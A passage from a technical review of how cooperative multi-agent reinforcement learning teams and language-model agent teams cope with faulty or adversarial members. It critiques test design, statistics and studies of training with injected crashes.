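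Keeping a separate record for each area makes the search find many different weaknesses instead of variants of one. In about 90% of the positions the search found, a weaker team did better than TiZero. For example, TiZero passed to players who were clearly offside and sometimes shot at its own goal. But from random starting positions, TiZero did slightly better than the reference teams on average, so ordinary testing would have missed these weaknesses.

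The same procedure could search over faults. Each stored item would specify which agent fails, when and how, and teams trained with faults could serve as the reference teams. In either case, the search keeps the largest estimates, and each is based on only four repetitions, so some positions are kept by chance. Replaying the stored positions with new random seeds would give unbiased estimates.

A simpler criterion requires no reference teams. *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Gross, Betten and Spieker, 2026) counts an episode as a failure if its return falls below a threshold based on the team's own ordinary results, such as two standard deviations below its average. This can flag starting positions in which no team could have done better. It can also miss a consistently mediocre team, because such a team rarely falls far below its own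 average.

Gross and colleagues also found a way to choose promising test cases without running them. Agents that share a reward should predict similar returns from the same situation, so the method selects starting positions where the predictions differ widely. In most of their experiments, this exposed more failures than random or genetic search alone.

### Averages that hide the faults

An average over all test episodes can conceal how a team copes with faults. Suppose that each of eight agents has a 1% chance of crashing at the start of an episode. Only 7.7% of episodes then contain a crash. Consider two hypothetical teams:

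| | Wins without a crash | Wins with a crash | Wins overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team A | 95% | 0% | 87.7% |
| Team B | 90% | 60% | 87.7% |

The two teams have the same overall score, although team A loses every time an agent crashes. A *fault-conditioned score* shows the difference between them because it averages only over episodes in which a fault occurred. Mguni and colleagues report such a score for their StarCraft battles, the win rate in episodes with at least one malfunction.

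The correction makes little difference when almost every episode contains a fault. It also introduces a bias if faults can occur at any step, because longer episodes are then more likely to contain one. With a 1% chance per step, a fault occurs in 18% of episodes that last 20 steps and in 63% of those that last 100. For a team that usually wins quickly, the score would exclude many of the easy wins but include a larger share of the long, difficult episodes.

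Experimenters can avoid this by deciding in advance which agent will fail and at which step, and by giving every team the same schedule. They then count all episodes with a scheduled fault, including those that end before the fault happens. Scheduling a fault in every test episode also avoids wasting most of the test on episodes without one. Without a schedule, only about eight of 100 test episodes in the example above would contain a crash.

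### Choosing a checkpoint with the test faults

During training, researchers regularly save the current policies as a *checkpoint*, and later choose which checkpoint to report. Mguni and colleagues evaluated their teams every 10,000 steps under the same malfunction settings and reported the checkpoint with the highest average return. This lets information from the test influence the choice of policy.

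One consequence is that the reported score is too high. If 100 checkpoints all have a true win rate of 50% and each is measured over 100 episodes, the best will appear to win about 62% of the time by chance alone. Some of this inflation cancels out when comparing two methods that went through the same selection, but a method whose results fluctuate more will benefit more.

The choice also changes what the experiment measures. In a shifted test, researchers should expose the team to the new faults only after making all decisions about it. If they use those faults to pick the checkpoint, they select a team that happens to cope with them. Likewise, a team trained without faults is no longer fully unprepared if researchers chose the checkpoint that did best under faults.

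The remedy is to choose the checkpoint using separate episodes whose faults follow the training distribution, or fault-free episodes if the team trained without faults. Another option is not to select a checkpoint. Mguni and colleagues instead average the last five evaluations for each seed in their table of final returns.

### Unequal exposure and tuning

A new method may also look better because only its teams trained with faults. RADAR's teams trained with antagonists, while most of the methods it was compared with trained without any. The test antagonists also came from versions of RADAR, so they may have resembled the ones its teams had practised against. Its advantage over those methods therefore combines the effects of the algorithm and the practice.

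Two further comparisons help separate these effects. Phan and colleagues trained independent learners with the same random antagonist ratios as RADAR, and RADAR did better, which suggests that its algorithm helps. They also trained a version of RADAR without antagonists. In the 16-agent factory, this version did worse than full RADAR when tests included antagonists, which suggests that training with antagonists also helps.

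Mguni and colleagues made a similar comparison to test whether it matters which malfunctions a team practises with. One team practised with a component that learns when to cause malfunctions, and the other with a component that causes them at random. The team with the learned component did much better.

Unequal tuning can also have a large effect. Li and colleagues improved robustness by 34.78% on average just by changing training settings such as the learning rate and early stopping, without adding any faults to training. A carefully tuned new method could therefore beat an untuned competitor by a similar margin even if its central idea contributed nothing. Using identical settings for both methods, as Mguni and colleagues generally do, rules out extra tuning for one of them, but the settings may still suit one method better. It is fairer to give each method the same number of tuning attempts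 and evaluate them all on the same validation faults.

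## How much does a team lose when faults appear only in testing?

A team trained without faults can lose every battle when an attacker corrupts one member's inputs. *On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues, 2020) altered the observations of one agent in a QMIX team to steer that agent towards harmful actions. The team's win rate in StarCraft II fell from 98.9% to zero. *Towards Comprehensive Testing on the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2022) tested QMIX and MAPPO teams that won 97% to 100% of their battles. False observations cut the win rate to between 0% and 66%, and replacing one agent with another trained to make the team lose cut it to between 0% and 6%.

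Both groups tested only deliberate attacks in a single game, so their results provide little evidence about ordinary breakdowns. Li and colleagues tested a much wider range of tasks and disturbances, including plain sensor noise and random actions.

### Eighteen tasks and 13 disturbances

Li and colleagues disturbed their teams only after training. Their 18 tasks come from four simulated environments, built on models of real robots or on real data:

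- a pair of robot hands that throw, catch, stack or turn objects (six tasks);
- small swarms of quadrotors that fly to their goals without colliding (six tasks);
- traffic signals on a grid of 25 intersections, and lines of cars that keep a safe distance (three tasks);
- between 6 and 38 solar inverters that hold the voltage of a power grid within safe limits (three tasks).

The teams learned with MADDPG, MAPPO or HAPPO, a relative of MAPPO for teams whose members differ. The researchers started from a default set of hyperparameters, the settings a designer chooses before training, such as the learning rate, and changed one at a time, which gave 34 versions. They trained each version with five random seeds and tested every team in 27 ways: once undisturbed, 13 times for robustness and 13 times for resilience. Across 18 tasks, this gives the 82,620 "experiments" they report, most of which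 are repeated tests of the same fixed teams, not new training runs.

Six of the 13 disturbances affect observations. They use random noise, false readings computed to change the agent's next action as much as possible, or false readings chosen by a trained attacker. Each of these three types is applied either mildly to all agents or more strongly to one. Another six replace actions with random, greedily harmful or learned harmful choices, applied in the same two ways. For the last disturbance, the researchers drew 50 variants of the simulator, with different solar output or speed limits for example, and recorded the worst result. Some variants also change the reward for events such as collisions, so a lower score does not always mean worse behaviour.

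### Levels, not drops

The robustness and resilience scores defined earlier are both average returns, the first with a disturbance present and the second after it has gone. To measure resilience, the researchers let a disturbance push a team off course, then started a new, undisturbed episode from wherever the team ended up.

Neither score subtracts the return that the team earns undisturbed. Suppose noise reduces team A's return from 100 to 70 and team B's from 60 to 58. Team A is more robust by this definition, although it lost 30 points and team B lost only 2. This score is useful for choosing which team to deploy, since A still does better in the noise, but it does not measure how much return either team lost.

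The resilience score also depends on where the disturbance leaves the team. In one task, two quadrotors reached a shared goal even with extra and larger obstacles. When restarted close to the goal without the extra obstacles, they accelerated too hard, overshot and could not settle. They had started farther away in their other episodes.

### Fault-free performance as a predictor

Designers usually tune a team for its return without disturbances. Li and colleagues tested whether this also makes the team robust by measuring how closely that return predicted its return under a disturbance. The correlation was strong for mild disturbances and weakened roughly linearly as severity increased. Severity correlated with the loss of predictive power at 0.85 for robustness and 0.76 for resilience (both p < .001).

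Part of this pattern is inevitable, because a disturbance too weak to change anything leaves the returns with and without it identical. The agreement weakens as disturbances grow, so in practice a designer who tunes only for fault-free performance gets some protection against small disturbances and much less against large ones.

The straight line also fits some disturbances better than others. The correlation was weak for disturbed actions (r = 0.37, p = 0.19 for robustness), mainly because MADDPG teams held up unusually well when one agent's actions were disturbed. Without MADDPG, r rose to 0.69 (p < .05), but this is weaker evidence than a trend that holds across all three algorithms.

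### Robust to what?

A team that does well under one disturbance may do badly under another. Li and colleagues correlated the teams' scores for every pair of disturbances. Correlations were lower between disturbances of different types (observations, actions and environment) than between disturbances of the same type. An analysis of variance, which tests whether groups differ on average, gave F(2, 153) = 9.53 for robustness and 14.51 for resilience, both with p < .001. The difference between disturbances that affect one agent and those that affect all agents was smaller (F(1, 142) = 4.36 for robustness and 7.00 for resilience, both with p < .05).

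They describe robustness to the different types as "uncorrelated", but their tests show that some correlations are lower than others, not that they are zero. The statistics may also overstate the evidence. Thirteen disturbances form 78 pairs, but the degrees of freedom in the first test imply 156 values, as if each pair had been counted twice. Removing duplicates would roughly halve the F values. The difference between types would probably remain significant, but the difference between one agent and all agents might not.

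None of these teams had trained with any disturbance, so the correlations show only whether teams that withstand noisy sensors also tend to withstand faulty actions. They don't show whether training with one would help with the other. Either way, a good score under sensor noise doesn't justify skipping the test with a misbehaving agent.

### Did MADDPG train with faults by accident?

The three algorithms did not differ significantly in overall robustness, but MADDPG coped better with disturbed actions, while MAPPO and HAPPO coped better with disturbed observations. Li and colleagues suggest that MADDPG copes better with disturbed actions because of how it explores. It adds random noise to the agents' actions throughout training so that they try new things. MAPPO and HAPPO also act randomly at first, but their policies become more predictable as they converge.

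If this is right, the MADDPG teams trained with slightly faulty actions in every episode. Their good scores would then result from unplanned fault injection during training, and the comparison, which was meant to cover three unprepared teams, would include one that was partly prepared.

The researchers did not isolate this cause. MADDPG also differs from the other two in learning from a store of old experience, which they credit as well in their appendix. They trained MADDPG teams with five noise levels, from 0.001 to 1. If the explanation holds, more noise should mean smaller losses from faulty actions, but they report only that the effect of more noise varies by task. In a separate regression on combined settings, no noise level had a significant effect on robustness, but that regression pools all 13 disturbances, so it could miss an effect confined to actions.

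They attribute MAPPO's and HAPPO's tolerance of noisy observations to a centralised critic, but MADDPG has one too, so this explanation is even weaker than the one they give for the other half of the pattern.

A direct test would train MADDPG teams that differ only in their training noise, including some whose noise decays to zero, and compare them under only the six action disturbances.

### What tuning can recover

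In 9 of the 18 tasks, changing a single hyperparameter affected performance more than changing the algorithm. Li and colleagues then chose the best combination of settings for each task. These combinations improved undisturbed performance by 52.60% and resilience by 60.34%, in addition to the 34.78% average gain in robustness mentioned earlier.

These are not ordinary percentages. The researchers divide each improvement by the amount that default training had achieved:

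(tuned return − default return) / (default return − untrained return)

A robustness gain of 34.78% therefore means that tuning added about a third as much as default training had, not that the disturbances did less damage. In a hypothetical task, an untrained team scores 0, and a default team scores 100 undisturbed and 60 disturbed. With the average gains, the tuned team would score 152.6 undisturbed and 80.9 disturbed. It would do better than the default team in both conditions, but would lose about 72 points to the disturbances instead of 40.

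The gains are also optimistic, because the researchers picked the settings and checkpoints using the same disturbance tests that they report. Their early stopping rule keeps the checkpoint with the highest combined score for undisturbed performance, robustness and resilience. The rule's effect is still informative, because it raised robustness by 13.62% but undisturbed performance by only 2.85%. This fits the researchers' observation that robustness keeps changing after undisturbed performance levels off, which a designer who watches only the ordinary training curve would miss.

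Of the individual settings, letting the critic learn faster than the policies helped most consistently (t(161) = 10.02, p < .001). Using the activation function Leaky ReLU, which slightly changes how each artificial neuron responds to its inputs, also helped when it was the only change, but its contribution was slightly negative in the regression on combined settings. Sharing one policy network among all agents usually hurt, but it helped in the traffic tasks, where the agents have similar jobs. Two standard techniques for stabilising learning, GAE and PopArt, lowered scores in these 18 tasks but greatly improved them in a benchmark of simulated walking robots. These settings are worth trying on a new task, but they may not help there.

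The researchers also applied their tuned settings to ERNIE, a training method that discourages policies from reacting strongly to small changes in their inputs. With these settings, ERNIE teams scored 65.83% higher in robustness and 89.43% higher in undisturbed performance than with the defaults. Both groups used ERNIE, so the comparison measures the effect of tuning, not of ERNIE itself. It suggests that designers who add a defence should tune again, or at least not rely on the default settings.

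### Faulty members in teams of language models

Developers often build teams from language models that have already finished training, so adding a faulty member to such a team is a test-time experiment. The most informative one so far is UnCoBench, a benchmark of 1,000 tasks presented in *Beyond Perfect Teammates* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). In each task, a main agent has to choose among three candidates by questioning several colleagues, each of whom holds private records. Each task was run in four versions with the same correct answer. In the first version, all colleagues are reliable. In the other three, one colleague at first answers for the wrong context, leaves out a necessary detail or does not reply.

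For example, the main agent may have to decide whether anyone qualifies to run a mine. Candidates must have passed a background check in March 2026, and only one otherwise qualified candidate did. The faulty colleague reports that this candidate failed a background check in April. The statement is true but irrelevant, and a main agent that overlooks the month will wrongly reject everyone.

The researchers tested 13 models as the main agent. The table shows the percentage of tasks that six of them solved.

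| Main agent | All reliable | Wrong context | Missing detail | No reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.7 | 90.7 | 95.7 | 95.8 |
| Hy4 | 98.8 | 91.2 | 99.3 | 96.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 99.3 | 74.1 | 88.5 | 99.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.7 | 45.8 | 77.0 | 97.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 92.6 | 14.5 | 73.8 | 89.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 77.5 | 7.7 | 47.5 | 76.1 |

As with the reinforcement learning teams, performance without faults is a poor guide to performance under a serious fault. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better than Claude Opus 5 with reliable colleagues, but 45 percentage points worse when one colleague answered for the wrong context. In the conversation records, Claude Opus 5 went back to question the faulty answer in 90.8% of these tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol in 46.6%, which may explain the difference. Silence did much less harm to most models because a missing answer is obvious.

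Several faults at once were much harder to handle than one. When three colleagues failed in three different ways, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 19.6% of the tasks and Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 45.2%. A general warning that some colleagues might be unreliable barely helped the four smaller models that received it, changing their accuracy by at most 2.2 points under any single fault.

The loss also depends on how the team is organised, but two experiments found different structures most robust. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) made one agent error-prone in six systems running on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. Performance fell by 5.5% in hierarchical teams, 10.5% in flat teams (where all agents talk to each other) and 23.7% in chains. *When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lost, delayed or corrupted messages in more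 than 29,000 runs. Flat teams succeeded 53.0% of the time, compared with 3.3% for chains and 3.2% for hierarchies.

The two results are compatible if a team's protection comes from having a second source for the same information. In the first experiment, the agent at the top of the hierarchy received several versions of an answer and could compare them. In the second, the flat teams did better mainly because evidence could reach the deciding agent by another route. *ResMAS* (2026) also fits this account, since resilience to random agent failures in that study rose with the number of agents and the number of links between them.

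### How much of the drop was avoidable?

UnCoBench has an advantage over most tests of learned teams because its loss is avoidable by design. The faulty colleague still has the right information and will give it to a main agent that asks the right follow-up question, so an ideal main agent could solve every task. When six of the models, acting as the main agent, were told exactly what to ask for after a wrong-context answer, four came close to their accuracy with reliable colleagues. The other two stayed far below it, so noticing the fault was not their only problem.

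The drops in reinforcement learning come with no such guarantee. When Lin's StarCraft II team stopped winning, the healthy agents may have responded badly to a compromised teammate, or the battle may have been unwinnable with one soldier working against them.

The tuning results of Li and colleagues narrow this down a little, since any advantage a tuned team had over a default team under the same disturbance was avoidable loss for the default team. But the tuned teams had not trained with the disturbance either, so the results do not show how much more they could have gained by training with it.

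## Does meeting faults in training help?

Training with faults has raised a team's score in some experiments and lowered it in others. Both results appear in each of two early studies, by Pina and colleagues with simulated lumberjacks and by Zhao and colleagues with StarCraft battles. Each group trained QMIX teams with and without faults, then tested both kinds of team under the same faults. The measured adaptation gain is the score of the teams trained with faults minus the score of those trained without them. It can be negative if the faults disrupt learning more than the practice helps.

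### One faulty lumberjack, then two

Pina and colleagues put six agents on a map of trees. Each tree has a level, the number of agents that must work on it at the same time to fell it. Felling a tree earns the team 30 points (5 per agent), and each step subtracts 0.06. An episode ends when no trees remain or after 100 steps.

One team trained for two million steps without malfunctions. In a second run, one agent acted at random from step 800,000 to one million. In a third, two agents acted at random from step 800,000 to 1.5 million. The teams were then tested for 100 episodes, with one or two agents acting at random from episode 50 onwards.

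Training with one faulty agent helped when one agent was faulty at test time. The team trained this way did as well as the team trained without faults in the first half of the test and better in the second half, so it adapted better with no visible loss of reward. When two agents were faulty at test time, the team trained with two faulty agents seemed to lose even more reward than the team trained with none, though both lost much of it.

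Pina and colleagues suggest that two failures at once confuse the agents while they are learning the task. However, the two training runs differed in more than the number of faulty agents. The double malfunction lasted 700,000 steps instead of 200,000, and was followed by 500,000 steps of normal training instead of a million. Any of these differences could have produced the worse result, and so could chance, since Pina and colleagues present their results as curves and do not state how many teams they trained. Some of the loss was also unavoidable, because four healthy agents cannot fell a tree that needs more than four unless a faulty one happens to move into place.

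During training, reward fell when the malfunction began and recovered only around the time the faulty agent did. A team with a missing member would earn less even if its learning were unaffected, so the drop alone does not show that the fault disrupted learning or that the healthy agents failed to adapt. To measure the fault's effect on learning, an experimenter would have to pause training during the malfunction and test the current policies with every agent working.

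Pina and colleagues suspected QMIX's mixing network, which combines the agents' individual values into one estimate for the team. They argue that an agent acting at random disturbs this estimate and therefore every other agent's learning. To test this, they repeated the training with independent Q-learners, which have no mixing network. The reward of these teams barely dropped when one or two agents became faulty, but it was far below QMIX's throughout.

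This is weak support for their explanation, because a team that has learned little cooperation has little to lose when a member stops cooperating. Pina and colleagues also report only training rewards for the independent learners, so it is unclear how these teams would have done in the test with faults.

A follow-up study, *Exploring Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Under Agent Malfunction* (Pina and De Silva, 2025), did not find the same steadiness. It trained four lumberjack agents with independent Q-learning and with VDN, and made one of them act at random from step 500,000. Reward fell abruptly under both methods. It recovered if the faulty agent returned to normal at step 800,000 and otherwise stayed low. Independent learners have no shared estimate for the fault to disturb, so their drop must have another cause. The simplest explanation is that the team was short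 a worker. Some trees in this task need all four agents, so the three healthy ones could have adapted perfectly and still not regained the team's old reward.

### The two-button grid

Zhao and colleagues begin with a simple task in which two agents on a 10 × 10 grid have 20 steps to touch two buttons. Each step subtracts one point and each button earns five, and the episode ends early if the agents touch both buttons. The starting positions never change, and each agent observes only its own location. In the test, one agent stands still for the whole episode.

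When one agent crashed, the healthy agent in a team trained with ordinary QMIX took the shortest route to the nearer button and then wandered about. In a team trained with crashes, the healthy agent touched the nearer button and then went on to the other one. Both teams completed the task when neither agent crashed.

This resembles the earlier example of two agents with two tasks, except that here the fallback does not lower the team's score when both agents work. After an agent touches its own button, it can wander or walk towards the other one, and the team loses a point per step either way until someone touches it. Ordinary training therefore gave the agent no reason to prefer either. Even a few crashes in training give it a reason to walk to the other button. It does not need to see its partner to know that a button is left, because the episode is still running. The grid shows that training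 with crashes can teach a fallback, but it is close to the easiest possible case.

### Fixed, rising and adaptive crash rates

In StarCraft II, Zhao and colleagues made crashed agents act at random and compared three schedules for the crash rate α:

- *Fixed*: α stays at 1%, 5% or 10% throughout training.
- *Rising*: α starts at zero and increases steadily to 10%.
- *Adaptive*: α increases when the team performs well and decreases when it does not.

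The adaptive schedule uses the rule

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + ρ(I(eₜ ≥ β) − αₜ)

Here eₜ is the team's latest performance, β is a threshold such as a 65% win rate, and ρ is a small step size. I is 1 if the team reached the threshold and 0 if not. With the crash rate α at 5% and ρ at 0.003, a success raises α to 5.285% and a failure lowers it to 4.985%. While α is low, a success therefore changes it much more than a failure does.

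The rule can be rearranged as αₜ₊₁ = (1 − ρ)αₜ + ρI, so α is a running average of how often the team has recently reached the threshold. A team that reached it in 30% of evaluations would eventually train at a crash rate of about 30%. The rule has no upper limit, so the adaptive teams may have trained at crash rates far above the 10% used in the hardest tests.

Zhao and colleagues add a *re-sampling* step to the adaptive schedule. They discard any random draw that crashes more than n × α of the n agents and draw again, because they expect such episodes to be too hard to learn from. Taken literally, this rule allows no crashes in a team of three until α reaches one third. Either the adaptive teams trained at very high crash rates or the program rounded the limit up.

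The table shows the mean and standard deviation of the win rate over five training seeds for two of the four battles. In one, three Stalkers fight five Zealots, and in the other, eight Marines, which also shoot from a distance, fight five Zealots.

| Crashes in training | Three Stalkers, tested at 1% | Three Stalkers, tested at 10% | Eight Marines, tested at 1% | Eight Marines, tested at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
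| None | 67.0 ± 15.5 | 56.9 ± 15.3 | 94.1 ± 2.3 | 71.6 ± 2.9 |
| Fixed at 1% | 84.8 ± 11.8 | 72.0 ± 13.8 | 86.9 ± 5.4 | 65.6 ± 4.4 |
| Fixed at 5% | 84.8 ± 7.5 | 72.7 ± 9.6 | 89.1 ± 2.4 | 68.4 ± 6.4 |
| Fixed at 10% | 86.9 ± 8.0 | 74.8 ± 8.2 | 90.0 ± 5.0 | 78.0 ± 4.8 |
| Rising to 10% | 84.4 ± 6.0 | 74.7 ± 5.8 | 94.1 ± 1.8 | 72.3 ± 2.9 |
| Adaptive | 88.6 ± 3.6 | 79.2 ± 6.7 | 94.2 ± 2.2 | 81.1 ± 3.1 |

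With three Stalkers, every kind of crash training helped. In tests with a 10% crash rate, the win rate rose from 56.9% for ordinary teams to 74.8% for teams trained at a fixed 10% rate and 79.2% for those trained with the adaptive schedule. With eight Marines, training at a fixed 1% rate hurt performance even in tests at that same rate. The rising schedule avoided this harm but brought almost no benefit in the 10% test.

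The other two battles showed smaller differences. When three Stalkers and five Zealots fought an identical army with a 10% crash rate, ordinary teams won 43.6% (± 11.3) of games and adaptive teams won 51.7% (± 2.2). When eight Stalkers fought an identical army at the same crash rate, ordinary teams won 68.6% (± 4.9) and adaptive teams won 71.3% (± 12.2).

Five seeds are few for differences of this size. A t-test that allows for unequal variances gives p ≈ 0.03 for the adaptive schedule's gain with three Stalkers at 10%, p ≈ 0.06 for the fixed schedule's gain in the same setting, and p ≈ 0.04 for the harm with eight Marines. None of these would be convincing after correcting for the dozens of comparisons in the full results. With a standard deviation of 15 points between seeds, an experimenter would need about 35 teams per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point gain.

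The adaptive schedule had the highest average in all four battles at every crash rate, but it was also tuned more. Zhao and colleagues tried 16 combinations of β and ρ and reported the best, whereas the ordinary teams kept the default training settings. The seven combinations listed for the three-Stalker battle average 71.7% in the 10% test, about the same as the fixed schedules. All seven beat the ordinary teams, which scored 56.9%, but only two beat the teams trained at a fixed 10% crash rate, which scored 74.8%. The evidence that crashes in training helped in this battle is therefore stronger than the evidence that adapting the crash rate did.

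Without re-sampling, the adaptive schedule scored 71.6% (± 10.3) in the same test, lower than the score for the fixed 10% rate. The limit on simultaneous crashes may therefore matter more than the changing rate. Zhao and colleagues did not try re-sampling with a fixed rate, which would have tested this directly.

### Where the extra wins came from

Coping with crashes can explain only a small part of the gains with three Stalkers. Training at a fixed 1% crash rate raised the win rate at that same rate by 17.8 points, from 67.0% to 84.8%. But with three agents, the chance that at least one crashes is 1 − 0.99³, or 3.0%, so only about four of each team's 128 test episodes would have contained a crash. Even if the ordinary teams lost all of these and the crash-trained teams won them all, the difference would be about 3 points. The other 15 must come from better play when nobody crashed, or from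 chance differences between seeds.

The same reasoning gives an estimate of how each kind of team did with and without a crash. Let q be the share of episodes that contain a crash, W₀ the win rate without one and W₁ the win rate with one. Then

overall win rate = (1 − q)W₀ + qW₁

With three agents, q is 3.0% at a crash rate of 1% and 27.1% at 10%. Zhao and colleagues tested the teams at both rates, which gives two equations in W₀ and W₁. For the ordinary teams, 67.0 = 0.970W₀ + 0.030W₁ and 56.9 = 0.729W₀ + 0.271W₁, so W₀ is about 68% and W₁ about 26%. The next table gives the results for the other teams.

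| Battle | Crashes in training | Estimated wins without a crash | Estimated wins with a crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Stalkers | None | 68% | 26% |
| Three Stalkers | Fixed at 10% | 88% | 38% |
| Three Stalkers | Adaptive | 90% | 51% |
| Eight Marines | None | 98% | 52% |
| Eight Marines | Fixed at 10% | 92% | 68% |
| Eight Marines | Adaptive | 96% | 70% |

These estimates assume W₁ is the same at both crash rates, although several agents crash together more often at 10%. For three Stalkers, W₁ could easily be off by 10 points because so few episodes contained a crash. Still, the estimates predict the win rates at a 5% crash rate, which the calculation did not use, to within about two points.

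In the three-Stalker battle, teams trained with a 10% crash rate had a win rate 20 points higher than ordinary teams when no agent crashed and 12 points higher when at least one did. In the test with a 10% crash rate, they gained 18 points overall, about 15 of which came from crash-free episodes. Most of the gain that looks like adaptation to crashes is therefore a general improvement in play.

The eight-Marine battle shows adaptation more clearly, because the ordinary teams already won about 98% of crash-free episodes and had almost no room to improve there. Training at a fixed 10% crash rate lowered the win rate by 6 points in crash-free episodes and raised it by 16 points in episodes with a crash. This is the expected trade-off between performance without faults and adaptation to them. On these estimates, such training raises the overall win rate only if each agent crashes in more than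 about 4% of episodes.

Training with crashes may have improved ordinary play with three Stalkers because the teams trained without crashes had not learned the battle well. Their standard deviation of 15 points suggests that teams from some seeds learned a good tactic within two million steps and others did not. A teammate that acts at random puts the team in situations it would not otherwise reach, and some of those may lead to a better tactic.

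Other changes to training can also improve results in this battle. In *Distributionally Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Robust Value Factorization*, Qu, Yeh and colleagues (2026) trained VDN and QMIX teams without injecting any faults, then tested them with noisy readings of the enemies' positions. Their method multiplies the value of the next state by a factor slightly below 1. This treats a small share of futures as worthless, and is mathematically the same as lowering the discount factor. Small reductions raised the win rate well above that of ordinary teams, but larger ones made the teams too cautious. In a separate task, controlling the heating and cooling of buildings, robust training sometimes improved performance even in the environment where the teams had trained.

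Comparing crash-trained teams with ordinary ones therefore cannot show by itself that practice with crashes caused the improvement. A third group of teams could train with the same number of random actions as the crash-trained teams, but scattered over all agents and episodes. If this group did as well as the crash-trained teams under a crash, the benefit would come from variety in general.

### How a faulty teammate disturbs learning

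Zhao and colleagues attribute the harm in the eight-Marine battle to noise. They think ordinary QMIX can already handle rare crashes in such an easy battle, so adding a few crashes to training mainly disturbs learning.

The agents learn from one shared reward, so each has to work out how much its own actions contributed to it. This *credit assignment* problem is harder when a teammate acts at random. Suppose a lumberjack waits beside a tree that needs two agents. Waiting soon earns the team 30 points if the partner is reliable, but does so only occasionally if the partner acts at random. The rest of the team may also fell another tree while this agent is doing something useless. The agent therefore needs many more episodes to learn that waiting was right. The number of trials needed to tell two actions apart grows in proportion to σ²/*d*², where *d* is the difference in their values and σ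 is the standard deviation of the return, so doubling σ quadruples the number of trials.

*Redistributing Rewards Across Time and Agents for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves a related result for methods that adjust policies directly, such as MAPPO and MADDPG. It shows that the variance of each agent's update grows in proportion to the uncertainty about what its teammates contributed.

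An experiment in *MAGIC* (2026) gives similar evidence. MAGIC is a training method that estimates the effect of an agent's action over several steps. In a StarCraft battle, the experiment replaced each agent's chosen action with a random one at a fixed probability, in both training and testing. With no replacements, MAGIC scored 83.4 and MAPPO 54.8. More frequent replacements made the effects of different actions harder to separate, and MAGIC's lead shrank. Every agent was slightly unreliable all the time, so the test supports the mechanism but does not measure the harm from one crashed agent.

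QMIX can also overestimate the value of joint actions when an agent is faulty. It estimates that value as the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best joint action at the next step. If an agent acts at random for a whole episode, that best joint action includes a good move that the faulty agent will make only by chance. The healthy agents then learn as if their teammate were about to recover. Programmers can prevent this by leaving the faulty agent's choices out of the calculation. In Lamenza and colleagues' work on data-collecting drones, the critic excludes a drone once it fails and estimates the value for the remaining team.

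Noise alone does not explain Zhao and colleagues' results, however. More crashes in training should add noise and so worsen play when nobody crashes. With eight Marines, the estimated crash-free win rate is 90% after training at a fixed 1% crash probability and 92% after training at 10%, although the share of training episodes with a crash rose from 8% to 57%. The estimated win rate with a crash rose from 47% to 68%. Rare crashes may disturb learning about as much as frequent ones while giving the team too little practice to learn a response. Alternatively, the harm at 1% may be partly due to chance, since the results come from only five seeds.

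### Newer comparisons

The closest recent comparison is less favourable to training with faults. In Lamenza and colleagues' matched tests, described earlier, training with drone failures gave no consistent gain. In missions without failures, the policy trained without them took 31.22 seconds on average, compared with 36.18 for the one trained with rare failures and 32.93 for the one trained with frequent failures, so the slowdown did not grow with the failure rate. Each policy was trained only once, so this uneven pattern could easily be chance. All three policies had also trained with mixed team sizes, which already gave them much of the practice that failures provide.

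Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained StarCraft teams for ten million steps, five times as long as Zhao and colleagues did. They trained some QMIX teams without disturbances and others under disturbances such as random actions, false observations or deliberately harmful actions, then tested them with one or two randomly chosen soldiers disabled. Most of these teams did much worse with soldiers disabled. Disabling a soldier is a different fault from any of the training disturbances, so this result does not contradict the gains seen when teams are tested on the same kind of fault they met in training.

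Lee and colleagues did much better with their own method, in which an attacker splits the team into two groups, hides them from each other and disrupts some of the smaller group's actions. In a team of five, the method worked best when the smaller group was limited to one agent, while a team of eight still benefited when that group could include up to four. Above a certain group size, the attack became too severe for the team to learn from.

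This fits two of the earlier results. Zhao and colleagues' adaptive teams did better when re-sampling limited the number of simultaneous crashes, and Pina and colleagues' team of six gained from practice with one faulty agent but not with two. The three groups varied fault severity in different ways, so the agreement is only rough, but it suggests starting with one failed agent at a time. The timing of faults matters too, since Mguni and colleagues trained better teams with learned timing than with random timing.

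## Can a team tell that a member has failed?

A team trained with faults may learn a single way of acting that works tolerably whether or not a teammate has failed, like the agents in the two-task example that always check each other's work. Or it may learn two ways of acting and switch when something shows that a teammate has failed. In both cases, training changes the policy's weights. Only the switching team changes its behaviour within an episode, and its weights stay fixed when it does.

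### What switching requires

A policy that uses only its latest observation may be unable to tell a broken teammate from a waiting one. To tell them apart, it needs either a signal that reports the fault or a record of past observations from which it can infer the fault. Researchers usually supply this record with a *recurrent* network, which keeps a set of numbers that it updates with each new observation.

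A network can use such an input only if it learns in training what the input means. Suppose a status input is 0 while a teammate works and 1 after it breaks down. In training without faults, the input is always 0. The update to a weight is proportional to the input it multiplies, so the weights on this input stay at their random starting values. When the input becomes 1 at test time, its effect on the chosen action is arbitrary. Memory has a similar problem, because training without faults doesn't reward a team for remembering the signs of failure.

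A policy can handle some faults without memory or a signal that a fault has occurred. In *Privileged Critic Training Enables Sensor-Free Thruster Fault Adaptation in End-to-End RL*, Castan and Olivarez-Mendez (2026) trained a single simulated robot to float to a point and stay there with up to four of its eight thrusters weak, dead or jammed open. In some versions, the critic received the true state of the thrusters during training, but the policy did not.

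| Training | What the policy receives | Success with four faulty thrusters |
|---|---|---|
| Without faults | Current observation | 4.8% |
| With faults, critic not informed | Current observation and memory | 4.0% at best |
| With faults, critic informed | Current observation | 66.4% |
| With faults, critic informed | Current observation and memory | 70.2% |
| With faults | Current observation, memory and true thruster state | 82.4% |

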